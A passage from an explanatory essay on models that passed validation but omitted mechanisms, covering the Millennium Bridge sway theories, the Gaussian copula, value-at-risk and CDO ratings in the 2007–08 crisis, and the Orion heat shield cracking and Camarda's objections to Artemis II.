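Within three weeks of the opening, Arup's Tony Fitzpatrick had attributed the sway partly to people walking in step, according to Bridge Design & Engineering's *Engineers pinpoint cause of Millennium Bridge sway* (2000). In this account, a few people happen to step together and the deck moves slightly. Others find it more comfortable to walk in time with the movement, their pushes add up, and the larger sway leads more people to do the same.

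Strogatz and colleagues modeled this idea with equations similar to those for fireflies that flash in unison. Each walker has a natural pace, and a larger sway shifts the timing of their steps more. Above a critical crowd size, people whose natural pace is close to the bridge's frequency fall into step with the bridge and make it sway more. The model reproduces the growth of the sway fairly well. But nobody had measured how strongly a moving floor shifts people's steps, so Strogatz and colleagues chose that number to fit the threshold in the north-span test. The model's agreement with that threshold is therefore not independent evidence that people fell into step.

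The Nobel prize-winning physicist Brian Josephson had rejected this explanation four days after the bridge opened. In a letter that Belykh and colleagues reprint, he compared the walkers to people standing up in a small boat, whose efforts to keep their balance make it rock more. In 2008 John Macdonald of the University of Bristol showed that walkers balancing in the ordinary way, without changing pace, can add energy to a bridge's sway, even if the bridge sways at a different frequency from their steps.

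Belykh and colleagues explain how walkers can push a bridge in the direction it is already moving without coordinating their steps or changing pace. In their example, two walkers mirror each other's movements. Both put a foot down at the same moment, one leaning left and the other right, so their sideways pushes cancel. When the deck moves left, one walker's leg becomes more upright and pushes less to the side, while the other's leans further and pushes more. This leaves a net push to the left, the same direction the deck is moving.

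To find out whether swaying or synchronised walking comes first, Belykh and colleagues simulated a growing crowd on the north span with three models of walking. Walkers could not synchronise in one model, could synchronise weakly in another, and had a strong tendency to synchronise in the third. In all three, large swaying began when the total damping fell below zero, and any synchronisation came afterwards. An earlier study with the third model, *Foot force models of crowd dynamics on a wobbly bridge* (2016), had given some support to the synchronisation account, but it kept the crowd size fixed in each run.

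Observations of real bridges also favour balance as the trigger. To walk in time with the centre span's 0.49 Hz, people would have had to slow to about one step a second. Low and Burnton report that in tests at about 0.49 Hz, people instead followed a snaking path, as passengers do on a rolling ship. In 2003 a crowd set the Clifton bridge swaying at two frequencies at once, and neither matched the average walking pace. Belykh and colleagues list about 30 bridges that have swayed under pedestrians, with very little evidence of synchronised footsteps on any of them. They add that the well-known video of the Millennium Bridge shows people's upper bodies rocking together, which does not establish that their feet were landing together.

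The balance theory also depends on an assumption about foot placement for which the evidence is limited. In the theory, walkers add energy if they place their feet according to how fast their bodies are moving relative to the ground beyond the bridge, but they can absorb energy if they go by their speed relative to the deck. Some laboratory work supports the first rule. The north-span test doesn't help much here, because the organisers had told people to walk at the pace that matched the bridge. Not all engineers have accepted the balance theory. *A Review on Comfort of Pedestrian Bridges Under Human-Induced Vibrations*, a recent survey, still attributes the sway to people locking into step. Arup now gives more weight to balance. Arup's *The Millennium Bridge* describes crowds making the movement worse as they tried to steady themselves.

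### Why the repair did not need the answer

The dampers had been working for almost twenty years when Belykh and colleagues published their theory. To choose them, Arup needed to know how hard people push when the deck moves at a given speed, and it had measured that directly in the crowd tests. Why people push that way did not affect how much energy the dampers had to absorb.

The rival theories also agree that the remedy is more damping. Strogatz and colleagues showed that people falling into step would produce a force nearly proportional to the deck's velocity, as Arup had measured, and people keeping their balance produce such a force too. In both theories, the critical number of walkers is proportional to the bridge's own damping. As with the spare fuel channels at Hanford, the engineers added more of what the unexplained effect was using up.

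A remedy aimed at synchronisation could have failed. If people had to step in time with a bridge to make it sway, a designer could leave the dampers off a bridge with a frequency of 0.4 Hz, because hardly anyone walks that slowly. Belykh and colleagues call this reasoning potentially dangerous, because the walkers in their model can make a bridge sway over a wide range of frequencies.

The mechanism therefore still matters for untested bridges. Arup's measurements covered only 0.48 to 1.03 Hz. Low and Burnton propose setting k to 300 at every frequency up to 1.3 Hz and to zero above that, and they ask for more tests.

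### Earlier swaying bridges

Other bridges had already swayed in the same way when Bridge Design & Engineering described the cause as "previously unrecognised" in June 2000. These examples come from the list by Belykh and colleagues.

| Bridge | Year | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Erlach footbridge, Germany | 1972 | Strong sway with 300 to 400 people crossing |
| Auckland Harbour Bridge, New Zealand | 1975 | Sway at 0.67 Hz during a demonstration |
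| Groves Bridge, Chester, England | 1977 | Sway when filled with regatta spectators |
| Footbridge at the National Exhibition Centre, Birmingham, England | 1990 | Sway at 0.7 Hz after major events |
| Toda Park Bridge, Japan | 1993 | Sway of more than 1 centimetre with up to 2,000 people |
| Solférino footbridge, Paris | 1999 | Rapidly growing sway |

The Auckland bridge is a large road bridge of conventional design, so the problem was not limited to slender footbridges. Yozo Fujino and colleagues published detailed observations of a crowded Japanese footbridge in an earthquake-engineering journal in 1993, seven years before the London bridge opened. In *Pedestrian-induced lateral vibrations of footbridges*, Ingólfsson, Georgakis and Jönsson (2012) date the first scientific descriptions of the problem to the 1970s but find that bridge engineers did not take full notice until around 2000.

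According to the Ingenia article, practising engineers did not know about the effect because the cases had not been widely published. It adds that none of the existing descriptions quantified the force, so a designer who had read them still could not have calculated it. That is a fair defence of leaving the term out of the calculation, but it doesn't explain why nobody tested the finished bridge with a crowd before it opened. Arup did so within weeks of the closure, and a few hundred people were enough to reveal the problem.

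The Millennium Bridge fits the description "validated but incomplete" better than Challenger does. Its designers' model was right about vertical movement but lacked the term that explained the sway on opening day. The model had never been validated for a large crowd walking on a deck that was free to sway. By 2001 the UK Highways Agency's loading standard included an upper frequency limit of 1.5 Hz for this effect, though Low and Burnton knew of no basis for that figure.

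## Credit and market risk models in the crisis of 2007–08

In the crisis of 2007–08, three large banks and an insurer each lost more than $20 billion on mortgage securities, many of which rating agencies had graded as almost risk-free. The models omitted economic mechanisms rather than physical ones. They left out a fall in house prices across the United States, lenders who took less care because they could sell their loans, and firms that drove prices down by selling in a hurry. Like the walkers on the Millennium Bridge, people in these markets responded to the system the models described, and some also responded to the models themselves.

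### Pools and tranches

A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a set of securities backed by a pool of loans or bonds. A bank sets up a separate legal entity to buy the pool, and the entity raises the money by selling investors claims on the borrowers' repayments. The claims are divided into ranked layers called tranches. Losses fall first on the lowest tranche, then the middle, then the senior. *The Devil Is in the Tails* (Donnelly and Embrechts, 2010) gives typical sizes of 5 per cent of the pool for the lowest tranche, 15 per cent for the middle and 80 per cent for the senior, so senior investors lose nothing until losses exceed a fifth of the pool.

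Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, use two bonds to show how pooling loans and ranking the claims on them can produce a safe security from risky loans. Each bond has a 10 per cent chance of default. The lower tranche fails if either bond defaults, and the senior tranche fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche has a 1 per cent chance of failing. If the bonds always default together, the chance is 10 per cent, and the senior tranche is no safer than either bond. The safety of a senior tranche therefore depends on how strongly defaults are correlated, which is much harder to measure than how often they happen.

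### The one-factor Gaussian copula

A copula is a function that combines separate probabilities, such as each borrower's chance of defaulting by a given date, into probabilities for all the borrowers together. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *The Formula That Killed Wall Street*, trace how copulas came into banking. In the late 1980s the mathematician Oldrich Vasicek began working out the distribution of losses on a large pool of similar loans. A decade later David X. Li, a bank analyst with actuarial training, treated a company's default like a death and borrowed copulas from research on pensions for couples, where one partner's death raises the other's risk of dying.

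The simplest version, the one-factor Gaussian copula, gives each borrower i a score:

A_i = √ρ M + √(1 − ρ) e_i

- M is the state of the economy, which all borrowers share.
- e_i is borrower i's own luck.
- ρ, between 0 and 1, is the correlation between any two borrowers' scores.

M and the e_i are independent draws from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so A_i has the same distribution. A borrower defaults if their score A_i falls below a threshold c, which the analyst sets so that the probability of default is p. If p is 5 per cent, c is −1.645.

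In a large pool the borrowers' individual luck averages out, so the share of loans that default depends only on M:

share = N[(c − √ρ M) / √(1 − ρ)]

N(x) is the probability that a draw from the bell curve falls below x.

If each loan in a pool has a 5 per cent chance of defaulting within five years and the correlation is 0.1, more than 20 per cent of the loans will default only when the number in square brackets is above −0.842. This requires M to be below −2.68. The chance of an economy that bad is about 0.4 per cent. The other rows repeat the calculation with different inputs.

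| Default probability, p | Correlation, ρ | M must be below | Chance that over 20% of loans default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | −2.68 | 0.4% |
| 5% | 0.4 | −1.57 | 5.8% |
| 10% | 0.1 | −1.53 | 6.3% |
| 10% | 0.4 | −1.00 | 16% |

If defaulted loans repay nothing, the last column is also the chance that losses reach the senior tranche. The highest rating is AAA, and anything below BBB is "speculative", or junk. By the historical default rates that Coval and colleagues reproduce from the rating agency Fitch, 0.4 per cent over five years corresponds roughly to a AA rating, while 5.8 and 6.3 per cent are both junk.

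A few good years are weak evidence of which correlation is right. Raising ρ leaves the average loss at 5 per cent but makes both very bad and very good outcomes more likely. The chance that fewer than 1 per cent of the loans default is about 4 per cent with a correlation of 0.1 and about 40 per cent with 0.4. If p really is 5 per cent, such a low default rate is therefore about ten times as likely in the pool with the more dangerous correlation, though an analyst who sees it might conclude that the pool is safe.

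### CDOs made from other CDOs

Middle tranches were hard to sell because they were too risky for cautious investors and returned too little for hedge funds. Banks therefore pooled them and divided the new pool into tranches, which produced a "CDO-squared". Most mortgage CDOs had this structure, because their pools consisted of tranches of mortgage-backed securities. CDOs built from other structured securities rose from 2.6 per cent of all CDOs by value in 1998 to 55 per cent in 2006.

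Coval and colleagues simulated how this affects errors. They began with 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5 per cent chance of default over five years and a correlation of 0.2 with the others in its pool. The middle tranche of each pool took losses between 6 and 12 per cent. They put the 40 middle tranches into a new pool and divided it into tranches at the same points. Then they changed the inputs and recalculated the ratings, given here without plus and minus signs.

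| Security | Original rating | Correlation 0.6 | Default probability 7.5% | Default probability 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round, middle | BBB | B | B | CCC |
| First round, senior | AAA | BBB | AAA | A |
| Second round, middle | AAA | C | BBB | Below the scale |
| Second round, senior | AAA | AAA | AAA | AAA |

When the default probability rises from 5 to 10 per cent, the first-round senior tranche loses about 0.01 per cent of its expected payoff, while the second-round middle tranche, which initially had the highest possible rating, loses half.

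The second-round senior tranche keeps its rating throughout the table, but this depends on the simulation's generous assumption that defaults in different pools are unrelated. If one event hits all 40 pools, the middle tranches fail together and pooling them adds little protection.

### House prices, lending standards and forced sales

*A device for being able to book P&L* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2014) explains that the records of subprime mortgages (loans to people with weak credit) began only in the 1990s. They covered years of almost continuously rising house prices and one mild recession. While prices rise, a borrower who can't keep up the payments can usually sell the house or refinance. Neither works when the house is worth less than the loan, and a nationwide fall in prices can put borrowers all over the country in that position at once.

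The rating agencies had little data on how mortgage securities behave together, so they relied largely on judgement. In 2001 Standard & Poor's set the correlation between mortgage securities of the same type at 0.3, the figure it used for companies in the same industry.

Whether this was a missing cause or a wrong number is debatable. The copula has a common factor, M, and an analyst who expected house prices to fall could have raised p and ρ. But no term in the formula links defaults to house prices, so nobody could enter a 20 per cent fall and read off the losses. Analysts had to know about the mechanism already and translate it into p and ρ by hand. Donnelly and Embrechts count the absence of economic causes among the model's main defects because it weakens stress-testing.

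The second omission was a change in lending. A bank that keeps a mortgage loses money if the borrower defaults, but a bank that sells it has much less reason to check the borrower's income. Subprime lending grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006, according to Coval and colleagues, while loans became larger relative to house values and more borrowers provided little or no documentation. Default rates from the 1990s came from loans made under different incentives. CDOs also displaced the traditional buyers of risky mortgage tranches, who had typically examined the underlying loans closely. In 1992, the economist Joseph Stiglitz asked whether the growth of such securities reflected "an unfounded reduction in concern" about screening borrowers. He also warned that banks were ignoring correlation and the possibility of falling prices.

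Forced sales were a third mechanism. Suppose a firm holds $100 of assets, bought with $95 of debt and $5 of its own capital, and its assets may not exceed 20 times its capital. If prices fall by 1 per cent, its assets are worth $99 and its capital is $4, so it may hold only $80 of assets and has to sell $19 worth. If many firms do this at once, prices fall further and force more sales. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, in *Modelling financial turmoil through endogenous risk*, add that falling prices also raise measured risk, which leads firms to cut their holdings again. The copula describes whether borrowers repay, but has no term for the price a security would fetch if its owners all had to sell.

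The insurer AIG came close to bankruptcy without the defaults it had insured against. One of its subsidiaries had sold insurance on $78 billion of the most senior tranches of CDOs with a mixture of assets, many of them subprime mortgages. Its contracts required it to hand over cash as security when the insured tranches lost market value. On these CDOs it had posted $2.7 billion by the end of 2007 and $31.5 billion by the end of September 2008, by which time the US government had stepped in with an emergency loan. Yet in March 2009, according to AIG's main regulator, the company had still not suffered a single credit loss on the insurance it had sold on senior tranches. Donnelly and Embrechts note that until 2007 AIG had not modelled these demands for cash at all. (Much of the fall in market value did reflect defaults that investors expected later.)

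### Value-at-risk and the 250-day backtest

Banks used value-at-risk, or VaR, to estimate potential losses on day-to-day trading. *To VaR, or Not to VaR, That is the Question* (2021) quotes the 1996 manual for RiskMetrics, a widely used risk system, which calls VaR the "maximum potential change in value of a portfolio" with a given probability over a set period. "Maximum" is misleading because losses can exceed VaR. If a bank's one-day VaR at 99 per cent is $10 million, the bank expects to lose more than $10 million on one trading day in a hundred, and VaR does not measure how much more.

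In the simplest calculation

VaR = z σ V

V is the value of the portfolio, σ is the standard deviation of its recent daily returns, and z, taken from the bell curve, is 1.65 for 95 per cent confidence and 2.33 for 99 per cent.

Bank supervisors agreed in 1996 on a backtest for these models. The bank counts the days among the last 250, about a year of trading, on which it lost more than its 99 per cent VaR. If the model is correct, there should be two or three such days. Up to four counts as a pass, five to nine can lead to a higher capital requirement, and at ten or more supervisors presume the model is faulty.

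Backtesting does validate the model, but only weakly. If breaches are twice as common as the model implies, and independent from day to day, the bank still passes about 44 per cent of the time. A loss just above the VaR counts the same as one ten times as large. In a calm year, the test covers only calm conditions. A low σ estimated from the recent past may predict the next quiet month very well, and the bank passes every backtest until the market changes. *Any Regulation of Risk Increases Risk* (2010) reports a related finding that shares with low volatility over five years tended to have higher volatility in the next five.

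The choice of probability can also hide a fault. Market returns have "fat tails", meaning extreme days occur more often than the bell curve implies. The figures below compare the bell curve with a widely used fat-tailed curve (Student's t with four degrees of freedom), scaled to the same standard deviation.

| A loss this bad or worse occurs | Bell curve | Fat-tailed curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day in 20 | 1.6 standard deviations | 1.5 |
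| 1 day in 100 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| 1 day in 1,000 | 3.1 | 5.1 |

The bell curve looks slightly cautious when used to estimate the loss exceeded on one day in 20, but it badly underestimates the loss exceeded on one day in 1,000. *Evaluating the RiskMetrics Methodology in Measuring Volatility and Value-at-Risk in Financial Markets*, which uses daily prices of 30 large American shares from 1996 to 2000, attributes RiskMetrics' good reputation to users judging it at the 95 per cent level (one day in 20), where fat tails hardly matter.

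### "25-standard deviation moves"

In August 2007 Goldman Sachs announced that one of its main hedge funds, which traded shares, had lost 27 per cent since the start of the year. Goldman's chief financial officer, David Viniar, told the *Financial Times* that the firm had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row."

In *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008) calculated how often losses of 25 standard deviations would occur if losses followed the bell curve. A loss of 2 standard deviations or more would occur on one trading day in 44, a loss of 5 once in about 14,000 years, and a loss of 7 once in 3 billion years. A loss of 25 would occur once in about 1.3 × 10¹³⁵ years. Commentators at the time had suggested once in 100,000 years, which underestimated the interval by a factor of about 10¹³⁰.

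The sensible inference is that the model was wrong, not that Goldman was unlucky. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), a book by the former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb, makes the same argument about an earlier failure. When the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management collapsed in 1998, at least two of its partners called the loss a 10-standard-deviation event. Such a day has a probability of about 10⁻²³ under the bell curve and about 10⁻⁴ under the fat-tailed curve in the table. Someone who initially favoured the bell curve by a trillion to one should, after one such day, favour the other curve by roughly ten million to one.

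Dowd and colleagues dismiss fat tails as irrelevant here because moving the decimal point a hundred places would still leave the event practically impossible. Whether that is true depends on the distribution, and under the one in the table, a 25-standard-deviation day occurs about once in 2,000 years. That is still too rare to explain several in a row, but a change in volatility could. If σ was estimated from a calm period and true volatility had since risen eightfold, a "25-standard-deviation" loss would be an ordinary bad day of about 3 standard deviations.

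### Rating models that failed on existing data

In *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations* (2010), Michael Gordy of the Federal Reserve and Søren Willemann of Barclays Capital tested two rating agencies' models against what happened. The security they studied involved no mortgages. It insured bonds of large companies against default, for up to 15 times the money investors put in, and it raised its stake after losses on the theory that prices would recover. The crucial quantity was the spread, the yearly price of such insurance, measured in hundredths of a percentage point. Standard & Poor's gave the first of these securities a AAA rating in 2006.

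In March 2007 the average spread was 32. Gordy and Willemann ran Standard & Poor's model forward from there 10 million times, and the spread did not go above 102 within a year in any of the runs. The actual spread reached 145 in February 2008. Moody's model did no better. One of these securities, which covered only financial companies, defaulted in November 2007, eight months after Moody's gave it the top rating.

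The crisis was partly precedented, since spreads in late 2007 and early 2008 were roughly similar to those of October 2002. Standard & Poor's model also failed on data from the quiet years between June 2004 and June 2007, when daily changes had almost twice the variance it implied and far more extreme moves. Gordy and Willemann's main suggestion is that the model omitted changes in volatility over time, which they note researchers had long known about in other markets. In April 2007, the rival agency Fitch said that the first of these securities did not deserve even an AA rating.

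The *Financial Times* reported in 2008 that Moody's had found a programming error in its model. When Gordy and Willemann tried the likely corrections, the model still assigned almost no probability to the spreads seen in 2008, so the programming error was not the main problem.

### The correlation crisis of 2005

For several years, traders had been using the copula to solve for the correlation that would produce a tranche's market price. All the tranches of a CDO share the same pool, so they should have given the same correlation, ρ, but they never did. The prices of senior tranches implied a higher correlation than those of the middle ones, a pattern traders called the correlation skew. Like the shifting efficiency estimate in O'Hagan's machine example, the skew was a sign of an omitted mechanism.

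In May 2005 the inconsistency cost hedge funds money. They had been selling insurance on the lowest tranches of corporate CDOs and buying it on the middle ones, in proportions calculated with the copula, so that gains and losses from a general change in credit conditions would roughly cancel out. On 5 May Standard & Poor's cut General Motors and Ford to junk. A default by one or two companies would hurt only the lowest tranche. The price of insuring that tranche rose while the price for the middle one fell, and the funds lost on both sides. Their rush to close these positions pushed the prices further apart. On some days no correlation entered into the copula could reproduce the market prices.

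The *Wall Street Journal* covered the affair on its front page and discussed the model's limits, but banks kept using the model. It failed again in 2007–08, this time for much longer. Analysts then repaired it by adding an effect it had left out, that lenders recover less of a defaulted debt when the economy is bad. They had previously assumed a fixed recovery of 40 per cent.

### Why banks kept a model they distrusted

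MacKenzie and Spears conducted 114 interviews with people in these markets, including 29 with quantitative analysts. They interviewed eight of the analysts before the crisis, so hindsight could not have influenced those answers. Five of the eight gave an opinion of the copula. Four were negative, and one of them called it "fundamentally flawed". The fifth, a junior analyst, liked its speed and convenience but conceded that it lacked fat tails.

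Five people are a small sample, and their objections were mostly technical. They disliked the correlation skew and a price that did not follow from the cost of hedging. They worked mainly with corporate debt and did not predict that mortgages would default together, so their distrust of the formula does not show that they knew what it omitted.

Banks kept using the model largely because of how they calculate profits. One quant called it "a device for being able to book P&L" (profit and loss). A CDO contract typically lasts five to ten years, and traders wanted to book the whole expected profit on the first day, in time for that year's bonus. Auditors had become stricter about this after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, but they would accept a valuation based on the model everyone else used. A bank's risk controllers used the same model to judge whether a trade was safely hedged,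 and a monthly survey showed them how far each bank's valuations were from the average.

A trader with a better model could even lose money. If other banks kept pricing with the copula, correct hedges might show losses for years, and the trader might be proved right only after leaving the bank. J.P. Morgan's analysts had developed the version of the copula that became standard, but the bank adopted it internally only a year later, because everyone else had.

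### Did the formula cause the crisis?

The ruinous losses came from mortgage CDOs, which cost Citigroup $34 billion, AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion. Rating agencies had assessed those CDOs with simpler Gaussian models, mostly without Li's addition, which concerned the timing of defaults. The trading desks that used the most advanced copulas had scattered losses of perhaps a billion dollars each, which a global bank can survive. These losses don't support the claim *Wired* made in 2009 that Li's formula had "devastated the global economy". MacKenzie and Spears give more weight to three decisions by the agencies. They estimated default rates from good years, treated mortgage securities almost like corporate bonds, and had separate teams rate the mortgage securities and the CDOs built from them.

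Donnelly and Embrechts show that the Gaussian copula makes joint extremes too rare. In a simulation of 5,000 pairs of values, it produced one pair in which both values were more than 3 standard deviations above average, while a rival copula with about the same correlation produced five. (The ratio is rough because there were so few of these pairs.) But the pool calculation, which also uses the Gaussian copula, gives a 16 per cent chance of heavy losses when p is 10 per cent and ρ is 0.4, so errors in the inputs probably did more damage than the choice of copula.

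Donnelly and Embrechts go further and call it entirely unjustified to blame Li's model, since academics had published its weaknesses before the boom. Embrechts had a stake in the question, having helped to popularise copulas in finance and warned about the misuse of correlation from 1998. The record supports him on the warnings, but that does not mean the people taking the risk had absorbed them. The head of AIG's subsidiary said in August 2007 that he could hardly imagine losing a dollar on its insurance. When MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed mortgage CDOs which correlation model it had used, he got a blank stare, because the firm had none of its own. These people relied on ratings or on their own optimism, and better information might have changed what they did. It would have had much less effect on the quants, who knew the model was poor and had good career reasons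 to use it.

Value-at-risk fits the description "validated but incomplete" quite well, since it passed regular tests, mostly in calm markets. The description fits the mortgage ratings badly because nobody had tested them against a national housing downturn.

The ratings also changed the market they described. Many funds could buy only highly rated securities, so a AAA rating was valuable. Two of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding securities that would still produce large AAA tranches. High yields usually mean investors see high risk, so these searches tended to select loans whose risk the rating model understated. In MacKenzie and Spears's account, this gaming helped cause the mass defaults that the models had treated as very unlikely.

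A somewhat stricter rating model might not have helped much, because issuers enlarged the senior tranche until it barely qualified for AAA and could have done the same under a new limit. By contrast, DuPont's spare fuel channels at Hanford remained a useful reserve because nobody earned a bonus by using them up.

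## The Orion heat shield, 2022–2026

NASA's Orion capsule carries astronauts in the Artemis programme, which aims to return people to the Moon. Engineers had put its heat shield materials through more than 1,000 simulated re-entries before its first Moon flight, Artemis I. When the capsule came back in December 2022, with nobody on board, pieces of the shield had broken away in more than 100 places. The tests had heated the material more strongly than the real flight did, and the gentler heating caused more damage. For the next flight, which carried four people, NASA kept the same kind of shield and changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere.

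### A shield that wears away

Orion returns from the Moon at about 25,000 miles an hour, and the surface of its heat shield reaches nearly 5,000°F. The shield is a dish 16.5 feet across, made mainly of Avcoat, an epoxy resin mixed with silica fibres and tiny glass spheres. *Artemisa II* (Marín, 2026) explains that heat breaks the resin down into char and gas. The escaping gas carries away much of the heat, as evaporating sweat cools the skin, and the char gradually wears off in a controlled loss of material called ablation. The gas has to escape through the char, so the shield depends on the char's permeability, or how easily gas flows through it.

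The Apollo capsules also used Avcoat, but in a honeycomb of more than 360,000 cells, according to Scientific American. Workers filled each cell by hand. Orion's first test flight, in 2014, used a honeycomb too. For Artemis I, NASA switched to 186 separately moulded blocks, which were easier to make and inspect but turned out to be less permeable.

Artemis I returned by a skip entry, in which the capsule dips into the upper atmosphere and slows, uses its lift to rise again, and then descends to the ocean. This lets it fly much farther before splashing down, which gives planners a wider choice of landing sites. The shield also heats up twice, with a lull in between.

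### The tests and the flight

Engineers did most of the testing in arc jets, machines that blow extremely hot, fast gas over a sample. In April 2021 they first combined the two kinds of heating the shield would face, from hot gas flowing over it and from radiation. NASA said these tests certified the shield for the lunar missions. While Artemis I was in space, Jeremy Vander Kam, who led the team that developed the shield, said in NASA's *After 15 Years, 1,000 Tests, Orion’s Heat Shield Ready to Take the Heat* that "everything points to a thermal protection system that's going to work great."

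The shield protected the capsule, and the cabin stayed in the mid-70s Fahrenheit. But pieces of char had cracked and broken off, leaving some holes more than an inch deep. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) warned that the same damage on a later flight could kill the crew. The shield might let too much heat through, or the debris might disable a parachute.

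In December 2024, after a two-year investigation, NASA announced the cause:

1. In the lull between the two dips the heating weakened, but heat that had already entered the Avcoat kept producing gas.
2. Porous char formed more slowly than it had in the ground tests, because the heating was less severe.
3. The gas could not escape through material that was not yet porous, so pressure built up until the Avcoat cracked and pieces came off.

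NASA had tried to reproduce the skip on the ground before Artemis I, but used much higher heating rates than the capsule met in flight. Stuff (2024) reports that the Orion team had overestimated the heat flow.

Darcy's law, the standard rule for slow flow through porous material, gives a rough idea of why stronger heating can be safer. The pressure that builds up behind a layer is about

μ L G / K

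G is the amount of gas that has to get out each second through a given area, L is the thickness of the layer, μ is the gas's viscosity and K is the layer's permeability. Heating increases G, but strong heating also turns the resin into porous char, which increases K. If a harsher test doubles the gas and makes the layer ten times as permeable, the pressure falls to a fifth. (These numbers are only an illustration.)

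### Why the harsher test was not the safer one

Engineers often test a part beyond its expected load and assume that if it passes, it will also survive milder conditions. This assumption holds only if the danger always rises with the load. It does for a steel cable, since one that holds 20 tons will also hold 10. But the Tacoma Narrows Bridge fell in a much weaker wind than its designers had allowed for.

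The danger to Avcoat was probably greatest under moderate heating, because very weak heating produces no gas and very strong heating produces porous char that lets the gas out. Tests at both extremes could therefore have succeeded without revealing the problem.

The engineers used the wrong heating rate and omitted a mechanism, the pressure of trapped gas. Arc-jet tests at the right heating rate would probably have cracked the Avcoat and revealed the mechanism, because a real block traps gas whether or not anyone has modeled it. A computer model with the right heating rate but no term for gas pressure would still have predicted an intact shield.

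### Evidence for the trapped-gas explanation

Investigators cut about 200 samples from the Artemis I shield. Before the flight, inspectors had noted that some small areas of the Avcoat were permeable, and none of those areas cracked or lost char during re-entry. This was close to a controlled experiment, because the impermeable areas had gone through the same re-entry.

NASA also ran 121 heating tests in eight series. In one, engineers put a block that was half permeable and half impermeable into the arc jet to compare the two. The Inspector General noted in May 2024 that engineers had recreated the char loss but not the exact conditions of the flight. NASA then improved the arc jet to match the measured heating more closely, and the cracking appeared in those tests.

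This is good evidence that low permeability was a main cause, but it is less useful for predicting how much material a whole shield will lose on a new trajectory.

The Inspector General's report describes two other failed predictions from the same flight, which had different causes. Three of the four bolts that had joined the capsule to its service module melted and eroded more than expected. The thermal model for the bolts had contained incorrect information, and once engineers corrected it, the model predicted more melting than the design could tolerate. The launch also damaged the launch tower, and repairs cost more than $26 million, against a budget of $5 million. Vibrations between 6 and 8 hertz shook open the tower's electrical cabinets, but NASA had concentrated its acoustic tests on frequencies above 150 hertz and recorded nothing below 20.

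### Camarda's objections

NASA had already installed the Artemis II shield, which had the same permeability problem. In December 2024 the agency decided to fly it anyway, on a path that would give gas less time to build up. The best-known critic was Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and specialist in heat protection. He set out his case in *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (Camarda, 2026) after a meeting at NASA headquarters on 8 January.

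Camarda mainly criticized the Crack Indicator Tool, a program that NASA used to judge when Avcoat would start to crack. Engineers had fitted it to small flat samples, 4 to 6 inches across. He said it used simplified physics and rules fitted to test data, and treated heat as the only load that mattered. It did not calculate how a crack grows or when a piece breaks off, which was the failure that had occurred. He argued that a crack changes how easily gas escapes, which changes the pressure, which in turn changes how the crack grows. Permeability could also vary by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 within a single block, so any calculated pressure was very uncertain.

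NASA also used Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly varied inputs to estimate the chance of a bad outcome. Camarda objected that varying the inputs cannot correct a model with the wrong equations. He is right in general, and the rating agency models of 2006 had the same weakness. His example was his own shuttle flight, the first after the loss of Columbia, for which a simulation had put the risk of losing the shuttle to one large piece of foam at 1 in 10,000. The foam came off during the launch and narrowly missed the wing. The near miss does not refute an estimate of the risk of loss, but it is surprising if the estimate was sound.

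He made several more specific claims:

- About 40 to 45 per cent of the medium and large chunks came off Artemis I during the first dip, before the lull that NASA blamed. Changing the path would therefore do little good.
- The Artemis II shield was even less permeable than the first one.
- Damp air and freezing on the launch pad could crack Avcoat before the flight, and the tool ignored this.
- Apollo's engineers had known that solid blocks would crack, and had chosen the honeycomb partly because its walls would stop cracks from spreading.
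- Avcoat had cracked and shed pieces in an arc jet test in 2019, and the programme had dismissed the result.

Camarda had only one day to read the technical documents, and much of the material is not public. He reports that when he raised his point about 2019 at the meeting, NASA official Amit Kshatriya replied that hindsight is 20/20. If Camarda is right, Orion is a weaker example of a validated model that omitted some physics, because one of the tests had shown the omitted effect.

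He acknowledged that his position was complicated by the failure of a much fuller simulation, which a retired NASA researcher had volunteered to build, to predict the breakage. NASA had no better model to use, so it had to choose between flying on the evidence from tests and not flying this shield with people on board.

### Crater and the loss of Columbia

Camarda compared the Crack Indicator Tool to the erosion model for Challenger's O-rings and to Crater, a formula that NASA engineers used to estimate damage to Columbia during its last flight in 2003. Insulating foam from the shuttle's fuel tank had struck the left wing during launch. While the crew were in orbit, the engineers concluded that the shuttle could land safely, but hot gas entered the wing during reentry and Columbia broke up, killing all seven people on board.

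Crater estimated how deeply an object would dig into the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the formula rested on tests with pieces no larger than about 3 cubic inches. The engineers' estimate for the foam was up to 640 times that volume, and the board's own best estimate was about 400 times. (Camarda gives a figure of over 6,000, which is much too high.)

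Crater did predict that the foam could cut right through a tile. The engineers discounted this because Crater had overestimated the damage in its small-scale tests and did not account for a denser layer at the bottom of each tile. They had good reasons to think the formula overestimated damage from small pieces, but no evidence that it would still do so for a piece hundreds of times larger. In any case, the foam had hit the wing's reinforced-carbon front edge, which Crater did not cover. When investigators later fired a similar piece of foam at such an edge, it made a hole about 16 inches wide.

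The comparison with Orion is fair on one point, the claim that the Crack Indicator Tool is conservative. Camarda heard NASA's engineers make that claim, and a tool with no term for pieces breaking off cannot support it by itself. The two cases are much less alike in scale. An average Avcoat block is roughly a foot across, two or three times the width of the samples, and NASA had also run heating tests on full-size blocks. Those tests still left out the curvature of the whole shield and the loads from vibration and air pressure.

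### NASA's reply

NASA based its case for flying mainly on the investigation. It argued that its engineers now understood the material and the conditions it would meet, so they could predict what would happen if either changed. Its teams agreed unanimously that the existing shield would keep a crew safe on a different flight path.

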